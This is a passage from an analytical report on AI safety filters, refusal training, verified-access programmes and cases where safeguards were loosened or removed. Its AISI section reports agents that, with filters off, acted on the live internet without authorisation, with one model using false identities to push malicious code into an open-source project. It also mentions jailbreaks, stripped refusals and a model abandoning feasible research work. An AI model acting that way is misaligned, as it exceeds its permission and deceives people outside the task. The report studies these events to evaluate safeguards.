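| No refusal training | 6.5% | 83.4% |
| Refusals plus Alpaca | 89.6% | 0.5% |
| Refusals plus trigger-matched examples | 28.5% | 4.4% |

The matched examples prevented most of the false refusals, but the paper's own figures contradict its claim that refusals fell below their original level. The comparison probably also makes the method look better than it is, since the model trained with Alpaca refused 96% of grade-school maths problems, and no developer would release such a model. With reinforcement learning, which rewards or penalises answers that the model generates itself, neither version refused any maths problems. In that setting, the matched examples cut false refusals from about 35% to 16%, but the share of harmful prompts answered rose from about 3% to 13%. All these figures come from searching answers for refusal phrases, a method that can misclassify them.

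*Refuse without Refusal* (Kim and Kim, 2026) instead changes the training answers to harmful requests. These answers typically open with a stock refusal and then give a reason. Because the opening barely varies, a model can learn to produce it whenever a request contains an alarming word. The reason has to fit the request, so training on it should teach the model to attend to what the user wants.

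Kim and Kim trained four open models on 1,024 ordinary examples and 256 harmful requests, with and without the stock refusal. With it, Llama 3.1 8B refused to explain how to blow up a balloon. Without it, the model gave instructions for the balloon, and when asked how to blow up a house, it warned of the danger and gave no instructions. The table gives results on two sets of harmless prompts, XSTest and OKTest, and two sets of harmful ones, AdvBench and MaliciousInstruct:

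| Model and training answers | Harmless prompts answered | Harmful prompts answered |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, refusal and reason | 39% and 41% | 2% and 2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, reason only | 71% and 60% | 2% and 6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, reason that names the requested act | 80% and 72% | 4% and 5% |
| Mistral 7B, refusal and reason | 49% and 55% | 1% and 0% |
| Mistral 7B, reason only | 75% and 77% | 4% and 6% |
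| Mistral 7B, reason that names the requested act | 83% and 85% | 6% and 8% |

On these tests, leaving out the stock refusal roughly halved Mistral's false refusals, but the model answered several more harmful prompts per hundred. On four tests that included jailbreaks, the reason-only versions did about as well as those trained with refusals.

Using a fixed opening seems to cause much of the refusal of harmless prompts, whatever the wording. When Kim and Kim began every reason with "Thank you for asking!", Llama answered only 44% of XSTest's harmless prompts, compared with 71% without the phrase. Using 15 differently worded refusals instead of one raised the figure from 39% to 55%. A developer who wants users to receive a clear refusal can therefore get about half of the improvement from 39% to 71% by varying the wording.

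Kim and Kim also tested whether models link the refusal to single words. They added the stock refusal only to training answers about requests that contained one chosen word. When the word was "shoot", the share of harmless "shoot" questions answered fell from 88% to 72%. The result for "money" is less clear. The share of harmless "money" questions answered fell from 60% to 36% when "money" was the chosen word, but it also fell to 42% when any other word was chosen. There were only 50 questions per word, so the difference between 36% and 42% is three questions.

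*FalseReject* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2025) takes the more direct route of adding 16,000 alarming but harmless requests to the training data. One language model wrote each request and another judged whether it was really dangerous. A request stayed in the collection only if at least one model in a panel refused it and a final check found it harmless. Each training answer identifies a harmless and a harmful reading of the request, responds to the harmless one in detail and explains the risk in the harmful one.

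Zhang and colleagues then trained five open models on a mix of about 1,300 of these examples and 12,000 general ones. For Llama 3 8B, the share of harmless prompts with a useful answer rose from 44.6% to 64.7% on the hard subset of OR-Bench, and from 57.4% to 98.8% on the collection's own test. Its safety scores stayed the same or rose slightly. A version trained on step-by-step reasoning handled only 17% of AdvBench's harmful prompts safely, and adding *FalseReject* examples raised that to 100%.

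These scores count a safe partial answer as a success on both harmless and harmful prompts. A model that replied to everything with cautious generalities would get a perfect score on both, even if it couldn't tell them apart. For example, if the nurse asked for a toxic dose and got general advice about overdoses, the reply would count as a success. The much smaller gain on OR-Bench also suggests that the model partly learned the style of *FalseReject*'s own prompts.

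Chen and colleagues start from similar data but also change how the model learns from it. Their method, GOAL, identifies the ten directions in which harmful examples change the weights most. It removes those directions from the weight changes produced by alarming but harmless examples, and leaves the changes from harmful examples intact to avoid weakening safety. The training also increases the difference between the model's activations for the two kinds of request.

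Llama 2 13B complied with 20% of OR-Bench's hard harmless prompts before training, 59% after ordinary training on the same kind of data and 73% after training with GOAL. Ordinary training produced about three-quarters of the gain that GOAL did. The model's safety scores didn't fall. GOAL raised Llama 2 7B's compliance from 26% to 77%, while the share of unsafe answers on one group of safety tests rose from 0.2% to 1.4%. Ordinary training slightly reduced Gemma 7B's compliance on OR-Bench, but a developer should probably still try it before adopting anything more complicated.

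### Judging the answer instead of the request

Safe-completion training, which OpenAI introduced with GPT-5 in August 2025, scores the model's answer for safety instead of rewarding a correct decision to comply or refuse. Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025), in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, describe two stages. The model first learns from examples to choose between a direct answer, a general answer without operational detail, and a refusal that gives a reason and suggests alternatives. Reinforcement learning then rewards each answer it generates by

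r = h × s

where h is the answer's helpfulness and s its safety, both between 0 and 1. Helpfulness includes useful alternatives as well as direct answers.

Suppose someone asks how thieves steal cars with keyless entry. The asker may own such a car or want to steal one. A flat refusal tells the owner nothing. A partial answer explains that thieves can relay the signal from a key inside the house, and recommends a signal-blocking pouch and a steering lock. A full answer would also specify the equipment and how to use it. With invented scores, the rewards are:

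| Answer | Safety (s) | Helpfulness (h) | Reward (r) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flat refusal | 1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Partial answer | 1 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Full answer | 0.2 | 1 | 0.2 |

Older refusal training would reward the full answer if it classed the request as harmless and the refusal if it classed it as harmful, so the partial answer would never earn the highest reward. If the user writes that he wants to steal his neighbour's car, OpenAI's policy requires the model to refuse even the general overview, so the partial answer would lose its high safety score.

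OpenAI also changed the rule that answers have to satisfy. Under its earlier policy on wrongdoing, the model was supposed to refuse requests that sought, or came close to seeking, advice or instructions. The new test is whether the answer would make the harmful act materially easier, so the model can give general information about many crimes.

OpenAI describes safety as a constraint, but multiplying the two scores lets a high score on one partly offset a low score on the other. If the grader gave the full answer a safety score of 0.7, its reward would be 0.7, higher than the partial answer's. The method therefore depends on the grader heavily penalizing even small violations.

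Yuan and colleagues tested the method on about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT users. In a controlled comparison, two versions of a model similar to o4-mini differed only in their safety training. They also compared GPT-5 with o3, an older model with refusal training:

| Prompts | Controlled comparison: safety | Controlled comparison: helpfulness of safe answers | GPT-5 compared with o3: safety |
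|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless | About the same | Slightly higher | Higher |
| Dual-use | Higher | Slightly higher | 9 points higher |
| Harmful | About the same | Over 1 point higher on a scale of 1 to 4 | 10 points higher |

GPT-5's safe answers were also more helpful than o3's for all three kinds of prompt. But the two models differ in many ways besides the training method, so the controlled comparison is better evidence of that method's effect.

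The large gain in helpfulness came on harmful prompts, where a bare refusal scores 1 and safety advice scores 2. A response can therefore gain a point by adding safety advice, without giving users what they asked for. But OpenAI's classifier labeled some arguably dual-use prompts as harmful, so legitimate users may have received part of the benefit. On clearly harmless prompts, which matter most for false refusals, the gain in the controlled comparison was small.

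Human raters who didn't see OpenAI's policy broadly agreed with the automatic graders. On 2,000 prompts about wrongdoing, they judged 90% of the safe-completion model's answers safe, compared with 87% for the refusal-trained version. They found the safe-completion model's answer more helpful in 53% of comparisons and the refusal-trained model's in 30%.

The remaining unsafe answers also tended to be less dangerous. On 620 biology prompts, 14.7% of GPT-5's unsafe answers carried a moderate or high risk of harm, compared with 42.7% of o3's. OpenAI's *From hard refusals to safe-completions* attributes this to the model staying careful about detail even when it complies. But in the controlled comparison, safety fell slightly on harmful prompts about wrongdoing, although Yuan and colleagues think the extra failures were mostly minor. The tests graded each answer separately, so they provide little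 evidence about attackers who split a dangerous task into harmless-looking requests.

Evidence from live use is scarce for all these methods. OpenAI took its prompts from real conversations but graded newly generated answers, and didn't measure how often users got false refusals before and after the change. The academic results come mostly from open models with at most 13 billion parameters. Kim and Kim found the same trend at other sizes, but tested no models above 80 billion parameters. Their automatic judge agreed well with human raters, but they checked it on only 120 examples.

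### Where to put a rule

A developer can make a filter less strict by changing its threshold, but making a trained model refuse less means changing weights that the model also uses for everything else. When Kim and Kim removed the stock refusal from 256 training answers, Llama's score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, fell from 52% to 47%, while Mistral's rose from 47% to 51%. These shifts may be chance differences between training runs, since average scores over six tests barely changed, but a developer can't know that without retesting the whole model.

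Retraining is also harder to undo than a filter change. If a retrained model refuses too little, the developer can return to the previous version and lose the retrained model's other improvements, or train again. With open weights, neither is enough, because users keep the copies they have downloaded. A developer can replace a filter without changing the model, as Anthropic did twice with Fable 5. Filters are also easier to test, because a shadow run needs only the new filter's decisions, while testing a retrained model requires complete new answers and someone to grade them.

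Some newer methods make learned refusals more adjustable. OpenAI's system card for GPT-6 Astra (2026) describes training the model so that OpenAI can make it refuse more dual-use requests from users flagged as potentially high-risk. OpenAI can therefore treat these users differently without a separate model, but the setting is limited to the behavior the model was trained for, and it needs its own tests. Developers can also steer a model's activations while it answers, and they can switch the steering off. *ALTSTEER* (2026) uses steering to add explanations and constructive alternatives to refusals without changing which requests the model refuses. That might give the nurse a more useful refusal, but it isn't designed to get her an answer.

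A filter can block, allow or reroute a request, but it can't write an answer that explains how to treat an overdose and leaves out how to conceal a poisoning. Judgments about how much detail to give therefore belong in the model's training, while rules that the developer expects to revise, or that should differ between users, belong in a filter. If the developer also trains the model to refuse the requests that the filter blocks, the model may still refuse the nurse after the filter is narrowed.

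For the most severe harms, it can still make sense to put the rule in both the filter and the model's training, so that the model's own refusals back up the filter, even though the rule is then slower to change.

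## Lifting a filter for verified users, or making it unnecessary

Neither a filter nor a trained refusal can tell a nurse from a poisoner who types the same words. A developer can verify who its users are and lift the filter for some of them, or it can train a model that lacks the dangerous ability, which reduces the need for a filter.

### One model under two names

Mythos is the same model as Fable but has looser filters, and access generally requires approval. Help Net Security names two routes to access, the Cyber Verification Program and the Life Sciences Verification Program.

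The cybersecurity programme began in April 2026 with a single level of access. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* describes the three tiers that replaced it in October:

| | Defense Access | Red Team Access | Specialized Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work allowed | Incident response, malware analysis, confirming vulnerabilities | Authorised penetration tests, writing exploits | Authorised attacks on critical systems, such as power grids |
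| Who can apply | Organisations and individuals | Organisations | Organisations |
| Approved users | No default limit | Up to 75 | Up to 25 |
| Target for a decision | Two days | Two weeks, currently longer because of demand | None |

Individuals show a government photo ID and may have to take a live selfie. Organisations also give their legal name, address and registration number. All applicants describe their security work. For Red Team Access, a testing firm needs evidence in its own name, such as an accreditation or a recent credit for finding a published vulnerability. A smaller firm without such evidence must have been registered for at least a year, employ at least two testers with certificates in offensive security, and show a recent report, contract or client reference.

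Some things stay off limits in every tier, including extortion, denial-of-service attacks, mass destruction of data and any request that states a malicious purpose. The programme loosens only the cybersecurity safeguards, so a security firm with access to Mythos is still subject to the biology filter. Anthropic warns that even approved users will have some requests blocked by mistake.

Members have to let Anthropic retain their data so that it can look for misuse. Anthropic's early application form, *Cyber Use Case*, excluded organisations whose contracts ruled out retention. Organisations with a retention exemption for Fable or Mythos can now keep that exemption for work on their own systems. Work for clients needs separate approval for each service, and Anthropic doesn't yet accept products that let customers prompt the model themselves.

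Business customers can get part of the benefit without joining. According to Help Net Security, they can use Mythos 5.2 through Claude Security, a tool that scans code for vulnerabilities and tracks repairs. The tool limits what users can do with the model, so Anthropic has less need to check each of them.

Access for biologists is much narrower. In a post on its support for scientists, Anthropic said it was setting up the life-sciences programme with the US government and had enrolled its first participants. Other professional biologists had to use the weaker Opus models. IntuitionLabs (2026), a software vendor, described the programme in September as invite-only, though by November organisations could apply. Anthropic is probably cautious because it judged that Mythos 5.1 could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known chemical or biological weapon.

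OpenAI has similar arrangements for cybersecurity and biology. AppSec Santa (2026) reports that on 30 April, two weeks after Anthropic's programme began, OpenAI restricted its GPT-5.4-Cyber model to verified defenders under its Trusted Access for Cyber scheme. For biology, OpenAI's *Life Science Research Special Access Program* admits only select institutions that have service agreements with the company. OpenAI acknowledges there that the standard safeguards can cause "high friction" for some researchers. It checks each applicant's identity, affiliation and authority to apply, and whether the research fits the institution's mission.

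### How good the check has to be

Verification leaves the request unchanged but lowers the probability that it is dangerous:

odds after the check = odds before × (share of malicious applicants who pass / share of legitimate applicants who pass)

The invented catastrophe filter from earlier blocked 5 dangerous requests for every 500 harmless ones, odds of 0.01. Blocking was worthwhile only if the probability that a request was dangerous exceeded about 0.2%. Suppose everyone it blocks applies for access, and the check admits 90% of the legitimate applicants and 9% of the malicious ones. Among those who pass, the odds fall to 0.001, a probability of about 0.1%, so the developer should lift the filter for them. Even a fairly crude check would be enough, as long as malicious applicants pass less than a fifth as often as legitimate ones.

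For the trillion-dollar catastrophe considered earlier, with its threshold of 2 in a million, malicious applicants would have to pass verification less than one five-thousandth as often as legitimate ones. A passport check can't achieve that, because it confirms a person's name but not their intentions. This is a good reason to admit security researchers within days but biologists only after much closer vetting.

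The formula also assumes that the person who passed the check is the one sending the requests, but outsiders can steal an account and employees can abuse one. Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) describes an earlier scheme that exempted some users from the weapons filters. Staff vetted these users by hand, checking each organisation's legitimacy, compliance with Anthropic's policies and information security. The report lists abuse of these exemptions among the ways to get dangerous help, though it describes this as unlikely. Anthropic also hired outside firms to watch for leaks of exempt organisations' API keys, the codes that let software use a model.

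Members of the current programme must replace their keys at least every seven days, so a thief who can't steal the next key has a week at most. That would be a serious obstacle to someone making a weapon, since a novice would probably need dozens of answers over weeks or months, according to the 2025 report, but it would hardly hinder a hacker who needs a single exploit. From 15 December 2026, Defense Access will stop accepting these keys. Red Team Access adds background checks and company-controlled devices, but organisations attest to these controls themselves, which is weaker evidence than an inspection.

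Anthropic's page gives waiting times but not the number of applications, approvals or abused accounts. Outsiders therefore can't estimate either share in the formula or tell whether the programme reaches most of the defenders who need it.

### Who gets left out

Some complaints about verification come from people who shouldn't need it. Anthropic says that anyone can patch known flaws without verification, but an engineer writing on ./techtipsy was blocked while fixing a flaw that Claude had just found. *I’m Sorry Dave, This Request Triggered Restrictions On Violative Cyber Content* (2026) describes a similar block in April, after the writer asked about new configuration options in Git, a program that tracks changes to code. Both blocks look like classifier errors. If a developer responds to such errors by asking users to apply for verification, users have to hand over a passport to get around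 the developer's mistake, and the developer has less reason to fix the classifier.

The engineer objected strongly to the identity check and pointed out that shops sell knives without one. The comparison works for his own repair, but less well for writing exploits, because one person can run an exploit against thousands of systems. Anthropic says that a company called Persona holds the ID and selfie, that Anthropic staff can view them when needed, and that Anthropic doesn't train models on them. This limits the privacy risk, but applicants still have to trust two companies instead of one.

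Others couldn't find a way to apply. In *Cyber blocks*, a thread on the forum of the coding tool Cursor, a developer of security apps complained that most prompts to Opus 4.8 failed. On its form, Anthropic referred the developer to Cursor, which replied that it would offer verification to large business customers first. A second thread, *Anthropic Cybersecurity Verification Program*, confirmed that individual plans had no access. Anthropic now accepts applications through outside platforms, but only if the platform provides an enrolment link. Applying went much better for AppSec Santa's writer, whom Claude blocked in the morning and Anthropic approved that afternoon.

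Freelancers have a harder problem because an individual can get only Defense Access, which doesn't cover penetration tests. Testing a client's systems also needs separate approval. A freelancer could register a company, but without an accreditation or a recent vulnerability credit, that company would have to wait a year and hire a second certified tester. Meanwhile, established firms get the stronger tools, which may help them win the freelancer's clients.

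An applicant's location can also matter. In an October version of the programme's page, Anthropic wrote that it considers the applicant's legal environment and the risk that someone diverts the capability or compels access to it. It is also more cautious with organisations that mainly serve military, intelligence or police customers. A later version of the page omits this list. The concern about compelled access is reasonable, because checking the identity of a hospital's security team can't stop a government from demanding the team's account. But the team may then lose access through no fault of its own, while the decision doesn't affect the hospital's attackers, who won't have applied to the programme.

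Anthropic also reviews every application for Specialized Access with the US government. Some US organisations regained access to Mythos 5 in June after the government approved it, while Anthropic was still coordinating with officials over other domestic and foreign partners. Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic Releases Fable, the US Government Restricts it* notes that the administration had never before ordered an AI company to restrict access to a model, and predicts that such interventions will become more frequent. A list of verified users would make it easier to apply them to some users and not others.

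A company's control over who gets verified is most troubling when the applicants are also its competitors. Will Brown of the AI start-up Prime Intellect, quoted in Futurism, said Fable 5's original limits on AI research felt as if Anthropic was telling the public that it didn't trust anybody else to do such research. Neither of Anthropic's verification programmes is for AI research. If the company created one, it would have to decide which of its rivals deserved its best model, and an outside body would be better placed to decide that.

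### A model that lacks the ability

If a model never learned a dangerous skill, its developer doesn't need to check who is asking for help with it. One way to produce such a model is to remove documents about the dangerous subject from its training text. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Deep Ignorance* by training models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on text without material about biological threats.

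The researchers then tried to restore the missing knowledge by training the models further on up to 300 million tokens of text about such threats. The filtered models resisted this for as many as 10,000 training steps, more than ten times better than existing protections that developers add after the main training. The researchers observed no loss of unrelated abilities. This resistance matters most for downloadable models, because their users can switch off an external filter and train away refusals.

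But the filtered models could still use dangerous information that someone supplied in the prompt or that a search tool found. An attacker who has a paper on growing a virus can attach it and ask what went wrong at the third step. To answer, the model needs the paper and a general understanding of laboratory work, which it can learn from harmless textbooks. Filtering therefore protects better against an attacker who lacks a rare fact than against one who needs help applying facts he already has. A much larger model might also work out a missing fact from related ones, so the results for small models may not apply to Mythos.

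The developer of a hosted model can check attachments and search results with a classifier, as Anthropic does for Fable. This check is still a filter, though a miss would do less harm. Nobody can enforce such a check on a model that people run on their own computers.

Removing knowledge from a model also removes the good uses of that knowledge. A vaccine researcher may need the same facts about how a virus infects cells as someone who wants to make it more infectious. With verified access, the researcher can get the full model. But if the knowledge was never in the training data, the developer would have to train a second model for approved researchers or give them the missing documents.

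A developer can also leave the general knowledge in and avoid training the model on dangerous tasks. Anthropic took this approach to cybersecurity with Claude Opus 5. In the tests described earlier, Opus 5 found flaws about as often as Mythos 5.1 but was much worse at turning them into attacks. The two models differ in other ways, but the results suggest that finding flaws comes with general programming skill, while exploiting them depends more on specific training. If so, a developer could make a model worse at exploiting flaws without making it much worse at finding them.

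Anthropic went further with Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 by limiting their ability to do AI research. According to *Anthropic отрицает, что обучала Claude саботажу пользователей* (2026), an article on the Russian technology site iXBT, the company changed their training to hold back skills that could directly speed up the creation of new AI systems. Anthropic says this shouldn't impair ordinary programming, hardware development or traditional machine-learning research. The Vietnamese news site Soha reports that Anthropic's Edwin Arbus also said the company doesn't lower the quality of answers about AI research while the model is running.

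The limit also applies to verified users, because Fable and Mythos share the same trained model. It may also be hard to keep the limit from affecting other work. iXBT reports that on open-ended research tasks of medium difficulty, Mythos 5.2 stopped without running the experiment in 63% of sessions. In repeated programming tests, it left feasible work unfinished in 6% to 13% of medium and hard sessions, versus 4% for Fable 5.1.

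iXBT presents these failures as a separate reliability problem, and Arbus says that over-caution also appears in Opus 5.5, which didn't have the training changes. Better instructions and supporting software reduced the early stops, which suggests that the model could do at least some of the work it abandoned. Even so, the failures were far more common in open-ended research, close to the area that Anthropic meant to limit. To find out whether the limit contributes, Anthropic could run the same research tasks on two versions of the model that differ only in this part of their training.

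Which substitute fits depends on who needs the ability, how closely it is tied to useful skills, and where the model runs:

| Situation | Verified access | Removing the ability in training |
|---|---|---|
| Few legitimate users | Suitable, since the developer can check each one | Suitable if those users can rely on another model |
| Many legitimate users | Slow and intrusive; narrowing the filter is usually better | Unsuitable, since all of them lose the ability |
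| Dangerous knowledge is separable | Suitable | Suitable |
| Dangerous and useful knowledge are entangled | Suitable, since approved users keep both | Likely to damage useful work |
| Hosted model | Suitable | Possible, but harder to reverse than a filter |
| Downloadable model | Ineffective once people can share copies | The better choice, though users can still supply the missing documents |

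## Removing a layer for everyone: cases and their results

Verified access and training a model without the dangerous skill both replace a filter with something else. A developer can also switch a layer off for every user and rely on the remaining layers. No company in the cases below published a controlled test of this, so the evidence comes from product documentation, news reports, a lawsuit and an incident during government testing.

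### Gemini's optional filters

Other companies build apps on Google's models through the Gemini API, which has two sets of safeguards. Google's *Understand and configure safety settings* describes built-in protections that app makers can't change or disable, which cover severe harms such as child exploitation, cyberattacks and dangerous weapons. It also describes adjustable filters for harassment, hate speech, sexually explicit content and dangerous content. The app maker sets a threshold for each category, so the maker of a violent video game can choose looser settings than a school would.

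Google loosened its default filter thresholds in steps. An earlier version of its documentation gave "block none" as the default for newer stable models and "block some" for most others. Google's *Safety and content filters* now gives "off" as the default for Gemini 2.5 Flash and all later models. The reason, according to Google's *Safety settings*, is "the model's inherent safety". Google is in effect claiming that the filters add little protection beyond the model's own training.

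The claim is plausible, but the documentation includes no measurement to support it. In a shadow run, Google could count the harmful answers that only the filters flag. An app maker who accepts the default can't easily do the same, because the default setting, "off", returns no safety data with the answer. "Block none" also stops the automatic blocking, but it presumably still returns the scores, since it is meant for app makers who apply their own guidelines.

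Other tests of Gemini don't settle the question. Gemini 3.1 Pro refused 96% of the openly harmful biology prompts in RefusalBench, which fits Google's claim. But FAR.AI jailbroke the same model in tests of whether it would help with chemical, biological and cyber attacks. Those harms fall mainly under the always-on protections, so FAR.AI's result is weak evidence against the optional filters' default. A fair test of the default would compare how much harassment or hate speech the model produces with the filters on and off.

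### ChatGPT's warning messages

In February 2025, OpenAI removed ChatGPT's warnings that a user's content might violate the company's terms. Bangladesh Pratidin's *OpenAI removes warning messages in ChatGPT* (2025) quotes Laurentia Romaniuk, who worked on model behaviour at OpenAI, as saying that the change was meant to reduce "gratuitous/unexplainable denials". Nick Turley, ChatGPT's head of product, wrote that people should be able to use it as they see fit, as long as they obey the law and don't try to harm themselves or others.

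Removing the warnings probably did little harm, because they blocked nothing. OpenAI told TechCrunch that the change didn't affect the model's outputs, according to Kowatek's *OpenAI tries to 'uncensor' ChatGPT*, a repost of the TechCrunch article. If so, it could only have made ChatGPT seem to refuse less often, without reducing actual refusals. A warning may still deter some users from continuing. To find out, OpenAI would have to compare how often people abandoned harmful requests with and without one.

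In the same week, OpenAI revised its Model Spec, the written rules for how its models should behave. BGR reported that OpenAI promised fewer arbitrary restrictions on debate while keeping guardrails against real harm. The revised rules still banned detailed instructions for building a bomb, according to heise online's *Model Specs*. Because the two changes came so close together, nobody could attribute any later rise in misuse to the missing warnings alone.

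### The self-harm rule in the Raine lawsuit

The same revision of the Model Spec is part of a lawsuit over Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian who died by suicide in April 2025 after months of conversations with ChatGPT. His parents allege in their *First Amended Complaint* that, before he died, OpenAI twice weakened its rules on self-harm to keep users engaged. OpenAI denies that ChatGPT caused his death.

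The complaint quotes three versions of the rules:

| Date | Rule on self-harm |
|---|---|
| July 2022 | Refuse content that promotes, encourages or depicts self-harm, for example by replying "I can't answer that" |
| May 2024 | Let users feel heard, encourage them to seek support and give crisis resources, but don't change or quit the conversation |
| February 2025 | Self-harm is no longer on the list of disallowed content, and comes under a section on taking extra care in risky situations |

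The two later versions also included an instruction not to encourage or enable self-harm. Jay Edelson, a lawyer for the family, told TIME that this contradicted the instruction to keep the conversation going. According to the complaint, Adam's use grew from a few dozen chats a day in January 2025 to more than 300 a day by April, and messages containing self-harm language increased tenfold.

OpenAI responded in court in November 2025 that ChatGPT had directed Adam to seek help more than 100 times, and that he had told the chatbot about suicidal thoughts that began several years before he used it (Claims Journal, 2025). OpenAI also attributed the harm at least partly to his "misuse" of ChatGPT (Hindustan Times, *From murders to suicides*). In *Our approach to mental health-related litigation* (2025), OpenAI says that the original complaint quoted his chats selectively and that the company gave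 the court the transcripts under seal.

The complaint's quotations, even if accurate, don't show that the new rules changed the answers Adam received. The quoted words of the 2022 rule cover only content that promotes, encourages or depicts self-harm, though the complaint treats the rule as a ban on any discussion of suicide. OpenAI published the May 2024 rules five days before it launched a new model, GPT-4o, so a comparison of ChatGPT before and after that month would mix the effects of the rules and the model. The revision may have caused the growth in Adam's use after February 2025, but a person in worsening distress may also write more. OpenAI's count of more than 100 referrals is also inconclusive, because a model can recommend help in one message and give a harmful answer in the next.

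The complaint contains evidence for another explanation, that ChatGPT's safeguards weakened during long conversations. It cites later OpenAI tests in which GPT-4o scored 100% for handling single-prompt requests for self-harm instructions, but 73.5% in conversations of several turns. The multi-turn test may also have used harder prompts. On the day the parents sued, OpenAI acknowledged that its safeguards can become less reliable as a conversation grows. If that happened here, a stricter rule might have weakened too. The parents could reply that a flat refusal at the first mention of suicide would have kept the conversations from growing so long.

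Restoring that refusal would also carry risks, since a person in crisis who is turned away may not try anyone else. Anthropic's work with the crisis-support organisation ThroughLine aimed to avoid such refusals. The alleged change is therefore better described as replacing one safeguard with another, and the dispute is over whether the replacement worked. Researchers could test this by training two versions of the same model, one on the old rules and one on the new, running both through the same long simulated conversations and having clinicians grade the answers.

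Grouping the lawsuits has not resolved any of this. The court's *Order Re: Petition for Coordination* (2026) places the Raine case among the ChatGPT Product Liability Cases in San Francisco, and The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026) lists twelve in total. The National Law Review's *The AI Reckoning Has Arrived* (2026) explains that in May 2026 it was still unsettled whether the law on defective products covers chatbots, and that OpenAI's filings call ChatGPT a service. Eight state attorneys general announced their own lawsuits against OpenAI on 14 October, according to *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026).

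OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026) describes other protections: parental controls, introduced in September 2025, and a planned feature that lets adults name a trusted contact. These may help some users, but they don't show whether the earlier rules did harm.

### Grok's sexualised images

The harm is much easier to trace with Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI. From late December 2025, users of the social network X asked Grok to alter photos of real women and children, for example to remove their clothes or put them in sexual poses. Grok made the images and posted them publicly.

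The New York Times' *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* (2026) reports that Grok posted more than 4.4 million images in nine days. By the newspaper's conservative estimate, at least 41% of them, or 1.8 million, were sexualised images of women. The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images* reports that the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a British non-profit, examined a random sample of 20,000 of the 4.6 million images Grok generated between 29 December and 9 January. Using AI to assist its analysis, CCDH classed 12,995 of the sampled images, or 65%, as sexualised, which implies a total of about 3 million.

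The CCDH figure is higher partly because it includes men and children. Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images* reports that an estimated 23,000 of the images showed children. That estimate is based on only about 100 images in the sample, so sampling error alone gives a range of roughly 19,000 to 28,000. CCDH also didn't assess whether the people shown had consented, according to Particle.news' *Estimate Puts Grok’s Sexualized Outputs at 3 Million in 11 Days*, so its total is not a count of victims.

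These counts show that Grok's safeguards, whatever they were, let through a huge number of requests, many of which openly stated what the user wanted. A filter on the requests, or on the finished images before Grok posted them, could have stopped many of them. The counts don't show that xAI had removed a filter that used to work.

The missing protection is more to blame here than in the other cases, because few steps separated the output from the harm. Someone who gets instructions for growing a virus still has to grow it, but a sexualised picture of a real person, made without consent, does harm as soon as it is public. Grok let users make these images with one public request. Other software could already make some of them, but the sudden surge suggests that many users wouldn't have gone to the trouble of using it.

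Particle.news reports that in January, xAI and X limited the image tools to paying users, added technical barriers, blocked the feature where it was illegal and banned edits that put real people in revealing clothing. According to Engadget, X restricted the feature on 14 January, but the separate Grok app could reportedly still undress people in photos.

The size of the restrictions' effect is unknown. CCDH's sample ended five days before 14 January, so it provides only a baseline. A second sample drawn in the same way would show whether the number of sexualised images fell, but it would have to include the app, since users may have moved there. The restrictions might not account for the whole fall, because some users may have lost interest or stopped because of the public outcry. Limiting the tool to subscribers would also reduce the total without making the filter better at recognising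 forbidden requests.

### The AISI tests with filters switched off

AISI's *Incident Report* describes what happened when the UK institute tested seven models in July 2026 with the developers' cybersecurity classifiers switched off. AISI wanted to measure the most the models could do. It gave AI agents (models that work through many steps on their own) a hacking challenge inside a simulated network and let them use the open internet to download tools.

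In 10 of the 122 runs, an agent took actions on the live internet that nobody had authorised:

| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Unsanctioned actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |

In the most serious case, Mythos 5 tried to insert malicious code into a real open-source project. It created false identities and used them to press the maintainer to accept the code, but the maintainer refused. AISI found no real-world harm, though it says that in several cases only human vigilance prevented it.

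AISI reports no comparison runs with the filters on, so its results don't show whether the filters would have prevented all of these actions. Several other conditions also contributed. Some prompts wrongly led the agent to believe that it couldn't solve the challenge within the rules, nobody had told it to leave outsiders alone, and no system monitored the runs in real time. Agents also misbehaved in some runs where they had the instructions they needed. Changing any one of these conditions might have prevented some of the actions, with or without a filter.

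A cybersecurity classifier might well have caught the malicious code but missed the messages to the maintainer, which could look like ordinary correspondence. It might also have blocked the hacking challenge at the first step. That would have prevented harm only by stopping the agent's work, so it would not have tested whether the filter could recognise an unauthorised attack during permitted work.

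AISI could run the classifiers over the saved transcripts to see where they would first have blocked the agent. That wouldn't show what the agent would have tried next. To find that out, AISI would need new runs with the filters on and a simulated internet in place of the real one. Mythos 5 misbehaved in 9 of 43 runs, or 21%. If the filters made no difference, 13 new runs would all be free of misbehavior only about 5% of the time, so 13 clean runs would be fairly good evidence that the filters help. This calculation treats the 21% as exact and the runs as independent. The July runs were not independent, because some agents found and reused accounts that earlier agents had left behind.

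### Filters on hosted models when refusals can be stripped elsewhere

Anyone with some technical skill can strip the refusals from a downloadable model. A determined attacker can use a stripped model, or a poorly guarded commercial one, instead of a hosted model with a filter, so the filter adds protection mainly on tasks that only the hosted model can do.

A hosted filter can also matter when a stripped model is good enough for the task, because many people won't look for a stripped model. The demand for Grok's images came from many casual users, and even a filter that a specialist could get around might have stopped most of them. A small group planning a cyberattack has much more reason to set up its own model. Before a developer removes a hosted filter because the capability is available elsewhere, it should test a stripped model on the same task and consider whether the harm comes mainly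 from a few determined people or from many casual users.

### What separates the cases

| Case | Other protection against the same harm | What still had to happen for harm to occur | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini's optional filters | The model's training | Depends on the category | Effect unmeasured |
| ChatGPT's warnings | Every layer that blocked anything | The user had to get past those layers | Effect unmeasured |
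| Self-harm rule | Replacement rules, whose adequacy is disputed | A vulnerable user had to be affected by the answers | A death, with the cause disputed in court |
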